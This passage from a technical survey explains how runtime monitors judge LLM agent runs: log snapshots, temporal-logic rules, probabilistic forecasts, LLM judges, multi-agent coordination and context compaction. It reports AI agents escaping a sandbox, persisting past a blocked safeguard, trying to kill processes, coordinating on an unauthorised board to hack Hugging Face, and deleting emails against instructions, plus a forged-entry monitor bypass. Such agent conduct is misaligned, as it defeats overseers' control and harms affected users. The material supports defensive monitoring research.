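Biswas does without markers and collects logs instead. Each agent has a log manager, which records the messages the agent sends and receives and its moves through a fixed life cycle:

| State | How the agent enters it |
|---|---|
| Waiting | It has not yet received a task |
| Executing | Its parent, the agent that calls on it, sends a task, or it resumes after a suspension |
| Suspended | It suspends itself, or its parent tells it to |
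| Cancelling | It gives up an unfinished task, or its parent tells it to |
| Cancelled | It has finished cancelling or compensating, and tells its parent |
| Terminated | It has finished the task, and tells its parent |
| Compensating | Its parent cancels a task that it had already finished, so it has to undo the work |

"Terminated" here means that the agent has finished its job, not that it was shut down. If an attempt fails, the same agent or another one tries again, and the log manager records each attempt as a new task.

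To take a snapshot for time *t*, the collector reads the root agent's log up to *t* and notes every agent to which the root gave a task. It then does the same with those agents' logs, and repeats this until it finds no new agents. This suits agents better than a fixed list of processes, because a helper recruited at 09:58 appears in its parent's log. The collector works out the queues from the life cycle. If A's log shows that it sent B a task at 10:00:00 and B is still waiting at 10:00:01, the task is in the queue.

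The method assumes synchronised clocks. To allow for small errors, Biswas suggests that if the collector reads a parent's log up to *t*, it should read the logs of the agents below that parent up to *t* plus the skew, the amount by which the clocks may differ. Suppose the skew is two seconds, B's clock runs fast, and the collector reads the log of B's parent, A, up to 10:00:00. B might stamp a report 10:00:01 that A, by its own clock, received just before 10:00:00. Without the allowance, the collected logs would include A's receipt of the report but not B's sending of it.

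The allowance can also cause the error it is meant to prevent. If the clocks agree and A cancels B's task at 10:00:01, B's log up to 10:00:02 records that the cancellation arrived, but A's log stops at 10:00:00, before A sent it. To correct this, the collector would have to discard every receipt that has no matching sending, along with everything that followed from it. Biswas doesn't discuss this case.

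His version of happened-before is also coarser than Lamport's. It orders whole tasks, with task *a* before task *b* if *b* can't start until *a* has finished. One can read this order from the plan before the run begins, but it doesn't determine whether a cancellation reached B before or after B made a payment.

The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no figures for how often the collected logs form a consistent picture or how long collection takes with a hundred agents. Much of the scheme is older than language-model agents. Biswas's 2005 master's thesis, *Hierarchical Web Services Compositions*, dealt with the same obstacles for web services that call one another. It included a snapshot method for synchronised clocks, a separate distributed snapshot algorithm, and methods for deriving a state that actually occurred from one that only might have. The 2025 paper sets out only the version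 with synchronised clocks.

### Which questions a snapshot can settle

Biswas sorts questions about a run into four kinds. The examples here are from the invented company:

| Kind of query | Example | Can a snapshot settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Is B executing? | No snapshot needed; the operator asks whoever runs B |
| Composite | Have A and B both finished with invoice 31? | Yes, if the condition stays true once it is true |
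| Historical | How many times has B been suspended? | Yes, but only up to the time of the snapshot |
| Relationship | What was A doing when B was suspended? | Only if a snapshot happens to catch that moment |

His doubt about relationship queries applies to snapshots that hold only current states. His own snapshots contain whole logs, so an operator could look up when B was suspended and read A's log for that time, though the answer would be only as reliable as the clocks.

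Composite queries depend on stable properties, Chandy and Lamport's term for properties that, once true, remain true in every state the run can reach. Deadlock is the standard example. If A is waiting for B, B is waiting for A and both queues are empty, neither will ever proceed. If the snapshot shows that a stable property is true, it still holds when the recording ends. If the snapshot shows that it is false, it did not hold when the recording began but may have become true since.

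Whether a property is stable depends on its exact wording. "B has reached termination on invoice 31" is stable because nothing can remove that event from B's past, but "B is terminated" can stop being true if A cancels the finished task and B has to compensate. Chandy and Lamport had the same problem with deadlock, which is not strictly stable if someone can break it. They handled this by numbering the phases of the work and asking whether phase *k* has ended. Biswas's log managers record each attempt separately, so an operator could similarly ask whether attempt 1 has ended.

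Even the stable wording, "has reached termination", can mislead. Suppose agent A finishes its part at 10:00 but has to undo it at 10:05, and agent B finishes at 10:06. Both have reached termination, but they were never terminated at the same time, and the job isn't done.

A monitor can use a snapshot to prove a breach of the supplier limit, because once the company has paid the supplier more than £10,000 in a day, that stays true until midnight. But it can't rely on a snapshot to approve a payment, because a snapshot that shows room for another £4,000 can be out of date a second later. The monitor has to check the remaining room when the payment is made.

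A consistent snapshot does not show that the work in it is good. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that it can contain a document that failed validation or a plan whose assumptions are out of date.

### Deciding on what has arrived

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, applies the happened-before relation directly to agents. He checks only what an agent could have learned by the time it makes a decision, not the state of the whole run.

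In his example, a TestRunner agent tests a change to a program, a Security agent looks for vulnerabilities, and a Committer decides whether to merge the change. The Committer may merge only if the latest news from both agents concerns this version of the program and is favourable. For the TestRunner, the rule is:

(*status* ≠ failed ∧ *status* ≠ pending) S *status* = passed

S stands for "since". The rule holds if the tests passed at some point and the status has been neither "failed" nor "pending" since then. A new round of tests sets the status to "pending", so an old pass can't justify merging a new version.

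To evaluate such rules, each agent's software keeps a vector clock, which has one counter for every agent. The Committer's counter for the TestRunner counts the TestRunner events in the Committer's causal past, meaning those that happened before its current step. Every message carries the sender's counters and the latest values of the conditions in the rules. The receiver copies whatever the counters show is newer than its own information, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite a more recent result.

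Bollig proved that the monitor always computes the correct answer for the events in the agent's causal past, and verified the central theorem with a proof checker. His own example shows how an agent can still act on outdated information. The TestRunner reports a pass, then finds a failure, and the second report is still in transit when the Committer decides. The rule holds for the events in the Committer's causal past, so the Committer merges a faulty change. A monitor with a log sorted by sending time would have blocked the merge, but only if the failure report had already reached the log. The Committer could first ask the TestRunner for its current status, which would reveal the failure but require waiting for a reply.

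The evidence so far comes from small tests. With four agents and the full merge rule, the monitor took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a different rule, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

Bollig also asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write two workflows with such rules from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions worked. In one attempt at the harder task, the coding agent first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, then corrected the error after its own tests revealed it. Neither task required the rule to distinguish between versions of a program, which the merge example depends on. Bollig reports no use of the monitor in a deployed system.

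## How does a monitor judge a sequence of actions?

To stop a bad payment, a monitor needs a way to judge the run as well as a record of it. It can check the record against rules about what has already happened, estimate how likely the run is to end in a violation, or give the whole record to a second language model and ask whether anything looks wrong.

### Counters and automata

The counter that enforces the supplier limit stores one number. Many other rules concern the order of events, and for these a monitor can use an automaton, which is a fixed list of states with instructions for moving between them. Suppose the invented company requires a manager's approval before any payment above £5,000, and each approval covers one payment. Two states are enough:

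| Current state | A manager approves a payment | Model B requests a payment above £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No approval in hand | Change to "approval in hand" | Block the payment and stay in this state |
| Approval in hand | Stay in this state | Allow the payment and change to "no approval in hand" |

The automaton needs the same amount of memory however many payments it checks. But it is too simple for real use because it does not track which payment the manager approved.

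*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that generates automata from written policies. A language model drafts each rule from a fixed list of tests, such as whether the agent calls a given tool or whether a total is at most a given amount. A person can then review the rule translated back into plain language. The checking itself uses no language model. ContrAgent keeps totals outside the automaton. Before each step, it works out whether a statement such as "today's total is at most £10,000" is true and passes only the answer to the automaton, so the automaton stays small however many totals are possible.

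Each rule in ContrAgent is a contract made up of an assumption, which describes what the agent's surroundings must supply, and a guarantee, which describes what the agent must then do. At the invented company, the assumption might be that the approval service returns valid decisions, and the guarantee might be that B makes large payments only after an approval. If the approval service returns an invalid decision, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by B.

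Some rules require an agent to do something later. If B must send the supplier a confirmation after every payment, an unfinished run cannot break the rule, because B may still send it. ContrAgent treats the duty as pending, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session, and reports a violation only if the session closes without the confirmation. A company that wants to enforce such a duty earlier has to set a deadline, for example by requiring the confirmation as B's next action.

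### A rule in temporal logic

Drawing automata by hand becomes tedious when a rule must hold separately for every payee. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order and timing of events, and one general program can check any rule within the part of the notation it supports. Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can cover every payee or every file, and "metric" means that it can include time limits. One of their rules allows no payment to a payee unless that payee appeared earlier in the account records:

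□ ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*))

In words: at every step (□), for every payee *p* (∀*p*), if the agent makes a transfer to *p*, then (→) at some point up to now (◆) *p* appeared in the account records. The monitor searches for the opposite, a transfer to a payee with no such appearance. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", a violation is:

transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(*p*)

To check this, the monitor keeps a set of account numbers. It adds a number whenever the account records return one, and looks for the payee in the set whenever the agent requests a transfer. Here is the rule at work on a different Tuesday at the invented company, where the supplier's usual account ends in 417:

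| Time | Event | Known payees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | A looks up the supplier, and the account records return 417 | 417 | Nothing to check |
| 09:10 | B requests £4,000 for account 417 | 417 | Passes |
| 11:30 | A reads an email that gives a new account, 902 | 417 | Nothing to check |
| 11:40 | B requests £4,000 for account 902 | 417 | Blocked |

The 11:40 payment is below the approval threshold and would bring the day's total to only £8,000, so neither the stateless check nor the counter would stop it. The payee rule blocks it, but that rule would allow three payments of £4,000 to account 417, so the company needs the counter as well. If the supplier has changed banks, the block at 11:40 is a false alarm, and the payment has to wait until an employee updates the account records.

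A monitor needs only a little more memory to enforce time limits. One rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested lets an agent export data only if it received consent within the past 24 hours. An export passes 12 hours after consent but fails after 48, so the monitor must store the time of the latest consent. The recorded runs had no timestamps, so the researchers wrote the logs for this test themselves. The test therefore shows that a monitor can enforce such rules, but not how often agents break them.

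### What the rules caught in recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through a monitor rather than testing a live agent. The AgentDojo runs in their main results came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, spent money, sent data out, or changed the settings of a system or device.

| Recorded runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
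|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 attack chains (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The false-alarm rate on AgentDojo could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%, because there were only 123 harmless runs. Approvals were almost entirely missing from the records, so the rules flagged nearly every risky action. The rates also varied widely by type of work. In banking, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also about four in five harmless runs, because attacks and legitimate tasks both usually involve moving money. For travel bookings, they flagged 16.5% of the attacks and 11.1% of the harmless runs. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo includes, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false-alarm rates from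 16.7% to 34.8%.

The researchers' own program and three existing monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so a programming error is unlikely. But all four relied on the same tool categories, which the researchers assigned by searching each tool's name for words such as "delete" or "pay". This method classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names correctly. With other ways of categorizing the tools, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

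A warning is most useful before the harm occurs. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in the remaining 29.9%. When a rule fires only at the final call, a monitor placed between the agent and its tools could still block that call. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked, such as giving up or trying another route.

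The payee rule shows how much a monitor can gain from using history. When Kekatos and colleagues used it in place of the general rule about spending money, false alarms in banking fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. Detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%, so the monitor missed about 53 more of the 576 successful attacks. The drop in false alarms was only from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but the payee rule also removed 75 false alarms in a pool of 700 harmless banking runs from many models. A similar rule for emails, which flagged only recipients missing from the user's directory, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

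History helps a monitor only if it comes from a trustworthy source. Kekatos and colleagues fooled a provenance check with a single forged entry, which defeated the payee rule in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. The forgery never worked when the monitor accepted only answers to the agent's own lookups. On runs without forged entries, this stricter version gave the same detection and false-alarm results as the weaker one, so a company that tests its monitor only on honest records can't tell which version it has. Even the stricter version doesn't help if an attacker controls the system that stores the account records.

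### How many alarms for each attack?

AgentDojo contains far more attacks than harmless runs, whereas a company would hope for the reverse. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is an attack that would succeed, and that the five general rules perform as they did on AgentDojo. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless:

| | Runs | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 70.1% | about 70 |
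| Harmless runs | 99,900 | 29.3% | about 29,271 |
| Total | 100,000 | | about 29,341 |

That is about 420 alarms for each attack the monitor catches, and it misses 30 attacks altogether. In general, if a share *b* of runs are attacks, the monitor detects a share *d* of them, and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the number of alarms per attack caught is:

1 + *f*(1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*)

The result depends heavily on *b*. If one run in ten were an attack, the same rules would raise about five alarms per attack caught. The payee rule helps only modestly. With its banking figures and one attack in 1,000 runs, it would still raise about 340 alarms per attack caught. To reduce that to ten with 70.1% detection, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

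Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could select runs for human review but should not block actions automatically. Even using them for review is optimistic if one run in 1,000 is an attack, because reviewers would have to look at 29% of all runs. If a company recorded its approvals, the monitor could recognise approved payments and would probably raise fewer false alarms, but the replayed runs can't show how many fewer.

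### Rules written for one procedure

Rules can do much better when someone writes them for a particular job. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of a bank, a hotel, a library and four other organisations, each with a written procedure. The procedure allows some requests and forbids others. This time the agents ran live, in simulated services, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model:

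| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The agent that had to follow the procedure from its prompt refused many requests that the procedure allowed, and this got worse as procedures grew longer. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, the agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent completed at least 77%. This comparison favours rules, because SOPBench provides each procedure as explicit conditions that a program can convert directly into contracts, and company policies are rarely that explicit. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's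 software.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs. With GPT-4o and the benchmark's main attack, their contracts reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1% of runs. The agent still completed 71.8% of the tasks that contained no attack, compared with 72.6% without the monitor, a difference of one task. The contracts blocked a risky call only if its target was outside the legitimate set for that task, and the researchers took that set partly from the benchmark's own record of the correct solution. This small loss therefore can't be compared directly with the 29.3% false-alarm rate of the general rules. The invented company could use its register of suppliers, but it would have no record of the correct solution for a new invoice.

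The two groups also got very different results on R-Judge. Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and concluded that most of the rest were harmful because of what a text meant, which rules about actions can't detect. Xiao and colleagues flagged 87.0% of the same unsafe records, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct. They derived their rules from the benchmark's own list of risk types, and their rules could also search text for patterns. Rules can evidently cover more of R-Judge than Kekatos and colleagues supposed, but rules built from a benchmark's categories may do worse on risks outside them.

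A formal violation may also be harmless. In recorded customer-service runs from the τ²-bench benchmark, Claude 3.7 broke one rule in 97–99% of the runs where it reached the right result. The rule forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. If a monitor had stopped the agent each time, almost none of those customers would have got what they needed. Before a company turns a policy into blocking rules, it should decide which violations justify stopping the agent.

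Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested whether showing an agent the state of its task is enough or whether the harness must enforce it. Their agent worked through purchasing projects in which some steps depended on others, and the user sometimes cancelled a step or mentioned a finished one again. With Qwen3-235B, run without step-by-step reasoning, the agent handled the entire project correctly in 38% of cases when it had only the transcript. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and direct instructions such as "already done" raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused wrong steps raised it to 98%. In one recorded case, the agent repeated a step that its checklist showed as done.

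The gate's advantage shrank when the model reasoned before each turn, and it depended on the gate being right. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text that a task was due, showing the record worked at least as well as the gates, and enforcement made a smaller model perform worse than with the transcript alone. A monitor can safely enforce "this invoice is already paid" if it has the bank's confirmation, but "the supplier seems satisfied" is a much weaker basis for blocking an action.

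### Forecasting a violation

The rules described so far fire when an agent requests a forbidden step. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to warn earlier, by estimating the probability that a run will remain safe. Their method has four steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe condition and describes the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no statements. For a household robot these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for more than ten minutes". Each possible combination of answers is a state.
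2. A program goes through recorded runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, a probability of 16.85%.
3. From these probabilities, the program calculates the chance that a run in a given state will never reach the unsafe one.
4. During a new run, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if the chance of remaining safe is below a chosen threshold.

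The table of states and probabilities is a Markov chain. In the basic version, the program adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that those missing from the recorded runs don't get a probability of zero.

Suppose the invented company builds such a chain for its daily limit, without this correction. From its past records it finds:

| Paid to the supplier so far | No more payments that day | Next request stays in the same band | Next request moves to £8,000 | Next request exceeds the limit |
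|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| £8,000 | 70% | 20% | – | 10% |

Let *v* be the chance of an eventual violation once the total is about £8,000. Either the next request exceeds the limit, or the total stays in the same band and the chance is *v* again:

*v* = 0.10 + 0.20*v*, so *v* = 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%

By the same reasoning, the chance of becoming unsafe from £4,000 is 0.30 × 12.5% / 0.90, or about 4.2%. The chance of remaining safe is therefore 95.8% after the first payment and 87.5% after the second. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would raise the alarm at 11:40, more than three hours before the third request. But nothing would have gone wrong on seven of every eight days that reach £8,000.

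Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off between early warnings and false alarms when they tested the monitor in a simulator on driving software that used no language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor predicted every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on the safe drives. The average warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to a hundredth of a second in another, which is too short to be useful. With a threshold of 70%, the longest average warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms no longer distinguished safe drives from unsafe ones.

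They also tested a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so that it could change its plan:

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
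| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, the monitor prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, largely by stopping the agent from doing its job. The warning was a better compromise for household tasks, although it relied on the agent to heed it. A 14% failure rate would be far too high for an irreversible payment.

The forecast also relies on the strong assumption that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there. If the company's states contained only the day's total, the forecast would be the same for a supplier with a dispute as for one without. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, but they calculated that a formal guarantee of accuracy for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even that many runs would not correct for a badly chosen set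 of states.

### A second model reads the trajectory

Rules and forecasts both require someone to define the violation in advance. A second language model can instead read the whole trajectory and judge whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request. At the invented company, this model might flag that B was about to pay a supplier whom the purchasing manager had told A not to pay, even if nobody had written a rule about disputes.

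OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model shows why a company might want a monitor to judge a sequence of actions. During internal use, the model was told to post some results only to the company's chat service, but it published them on a public code-sharing site outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In another case, a safeguard stopped the model's first attempt to obtain solutions it wasn't allowed to use, but the model kept trying through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and then added a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the monitor is a language model, but it would be hard to write a fixed rule for this task.

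The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. A temporary halt does less damage than a refusal, so it can be worthwhile even when some alarms are false, though it adds work for the people who respond. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

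To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of internal situations where it had previously misbehaved, though it didn't always attempt the same action again. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that every action they missed was of low severity. One missed action, which some readers might consider more serious, was an attempt to end every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It failed only because the command timed out.

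OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it tested or the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, so nobody outside the company can repeat the base-rate calculation for this monitor. The test also couldn't measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work, because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but the company might not have noticed a failure that the monitor missed.

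Published comparisons of model judges give mixed results. On SOPBench, the second model blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks but let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted ones. It judged each call against the procedure, so the result is weak evidence about a model that reviews a trajectory for serious misconduct. On R-Judge, Xiao and colleagues compare methods by F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe records found with the share of alarms that are correct. GPT-4o scored 74.4%, people about 89% and ContrAgent 91.8%. A newer judge, which used a Gemini 2 model and looked up similar past cases, did better than ContrAgent. A judge's performance therefore depends heavily on the model used and the information it receives.

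Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, note that rewording or reformatting the evidence can change a model's judgement, and that a long trajectory may not fit into the model's context. The evidence may also be incomplete. In their example, an agent runs a script with an innocent name. The script creates an unauthorised folder, which a later step deletes. The log shows only that the script ran, and the final state of the computer looks clean, so even a perfect reading of the log would miss the violation. Their evaluation system checks the relevant part of the computer after each step, then tests the sequence against temporal-logic rules. It records only the facts needed to test those rules, because capturing everything at every step would take too many resources.

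A company can also combine rules with a check on the meaning of text. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical flight whose cargo form has an ordinary entry in the cargo field but mentions ammunition in the free text. A rule about routes and a rule about earlier permissions would both let the flight pass, so a monitor must combine them with a check on the text to block it. The text check can return "not sure", so a guess doesn't automatically lead to a refusal. In simulations, the combined monitor stopped every attack without a false alarm, while each single check and each pair of checks missed a substantial share of the attacks. The researchers designed these scenarios themselves, and the system has not been used on real cargo forms.

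### When many agents act together

A monitor can judge each agent correctly and still miss what the agents do jointly. Suppose the invented company starts three copies of model B in separate runs, each with its own counter, and each copy pays the same supplier £4,000. Each counter shows £4,000, although £12,000 has left the account. A shared counter would solve this, but only because the company already knows the total matters. If the agents cooperate in a way nobody planned, the company may not know which records to combine.

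In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an attack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board although each had its own sandbox, according to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

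A monitor that read each trajectory separately would have seen only one agent's part of this effort at a time. It might well have found that part suspicious, but it could not have shown that hundreds of agents were working towards the same end. This is an inference about separate monitoring in general, not evidence that such a monitor was running in July and failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI claims in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected it as unsafe.

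The response to warnings was also a problem. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

To detect agents acting together, a monitor has to compare trajectories across runs and check the places where agents can leave messages for one another. Hand-off records are not enough, because a harness writes them only when one agent passes a task to another through it. At the invented company, two copies of B could exchange information through the notes field of a supplier's file. Each copy would appear to be reading and editing an ordinary record, and a monitor would detect the exchange only if it linked one copy's edits to the other's reads.

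## What is lost when context is shortened or handed on?

An agent can go wrong even when the harness keeps a perfect log of the run, because a model chooses its next step only from its context. In a long run, that context is usually a shortened version of what happened, and after a hand-off it may be another model's account. The purchasing manager's instruction not to pay a supplier can therefore be missing from model B's context even though the log records it.

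### Compaction step by step

Models read text as tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and every model has a limit on how many tokens its context can hold. When a run approaches the limit, the harness compacts the context, usually in five steps:

1. After each action, the harness compares the length of the context with a threshold, for example 100,000 tokens for a model that can hold 128,000.
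2. Once the context passes the threshold, the harness adds a fixed instruction to summarise the goal, the progress so far, any open problems and the next steps.
3. A model writes the summary. This is usually the model doing the task, but it can be a cheaper one.
4. The harness replaces the old context with the summary and a few parts that it keeps word for word.
5. The agent takes its next step from this new context. At the next compaction, a model summarises the old summary together with the newer steps.

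Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), a method for training agents to compact their own context, keeps the task instruction and the last *k* steps, with the summary placed between them. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a similar training method, normally keeps the last two steps but not the user's original request, which the summary has to restate. A rule in the user's opening message is therefore safe in *RECAP* but could be lost or altered in *CompactionRL*. If the purchasing manager's message arrived at invoice 12 and the harness compacts after invoice 80, neither design keeps it word for word.

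Summaries also don't grow in proportion to the history they replace. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on histories of different lengths. With about 2,000 tokens of history, the summaries averaged 981 tokens, or 48% of the original. With about 98,000 tokens, they averaged 3,015, or 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference.

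Each model then summarised the same history ten times. For gpt-oss-120b, the standard deviation of the summary's length rose from 20% of the average at 4,000 tokens to 69% at 96,000, and the summaries became less alike in content. An employee who finds the manager's instruction in one summary has weak evidence that the next summary will include it.

### Four forms of hand-off

When A passes a case to B, the harness can give B the full transcript, a written summary, a set of fixed fields or a pointer to a shared record:

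| Form | What B receives | What can go missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything in A's context, including A's mistakes | Nothing in transit, but B may overlook a line in a long text | B has to process the whole text and may run out of room |
| Written summary | A's account of the case | Anything A omits or changes | One more model call |
| Structured fields | Supplier, amount, account number and due date | Anything that has no field | Someone must design the fields in advance |
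| Pointer | The location of A's log | Nothing in storage, but B may not open the log or may search for the wrong thing | Extra tool calls, and B needs access to the log |

Even a full transcript carries some risk. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which long contexts reduced models' accuracy by 14–85% although all the relevant information was present. Structured fields are the easiest form for a program to check, since it can refuse a hand-off with an empty field, but they can carry a dispute only if the company thought to include a field for it. A harness can also combine the forms, for example by sending the payment details as fields, the manager's message word for word and a pointer to everything else.

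Compaction is in effect a hand-off from a model to itself, and Jiang and colleagues prompt the model for a "handoff summary". The model has no memory outside its context, so once the summary replaces the history, the model has no more information about the omitted parts than a different model would.

Chen and colleagues describe a programming agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. After the agent finished the first file, the summary of its context misstated the task as removing the function everywhere. The agent did so and broke the program. Each step was consistent with the summary, so there was no sign of an error until the tests failed. In their workloads, about 90% of compaction failures came from omissions, and the rest involved invented or altered information.

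### Instructions that disappear

The omissions that matter most for monitoring are those of side constraints. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for instructions about how to carry out a task, such as "show me the draft before sending anything", that remain in force until the user changes them or their scope ends. An agent that loses a side constraint still has its goal, so it can appear to make good progress.

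Wang and colleagues found that compactors preserved an average of 17% of the side constraints in users' first messages. They used histories of about 100,000 tokens, 50 each from ordinary chats, runs with many tool calls, and long research tasks. In each case, they added one of 15 constraints to the first user message, compacted the history and had another model check whether the constraint was still there. They tested 750 cases for each kind of history.

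Retention varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, retained between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, because the constraint was at the beginning. Retention was higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90% in the best case at 10,000 tokens. Emphasis helped less. When the user called the constraint important and said it applied for the rest of the session, retention with one model and prompt rose from 9.1% to 24.1%.

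The researchers had inserted these constraints into unrelated histories, so a summariser might reasonably have treated them as irrelevant. To address this, they also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes to a program. Each constraint came with the record of a coding agent working on that issue. The best compactor preserved only 28.6% of them, and some of those survived because the agent had repeated the constraint as it worked.

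A smaller experiment shows what a lost constraint can do. After a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm first, Wang and colleagues asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. At 100,000 tokens the harness compacted the context, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue without authorising any deletion:

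| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

The constraint was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It was present in the other 25, and the agent deleted emails in two (8%). Losing the constraint made a violation much more likely, but the agent can still violate a constraint that survives, as it also did in the 13 deletions after a fresh reminder. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue". If each seed produced one summary, the experiment includes only 20 different summaries, and the percentages are less certain than a sample of 100 would suggest.

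### Why task scores barely change

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that long tasks often don't fail even though summaries omit this much. They ran agents on three demanding benchmarks that had them reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch or train small models, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest.

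For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse at reproducing papers when its context was compacted often. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. This part of the study used three papers and two runs for each setting, so it could have missed small effects.

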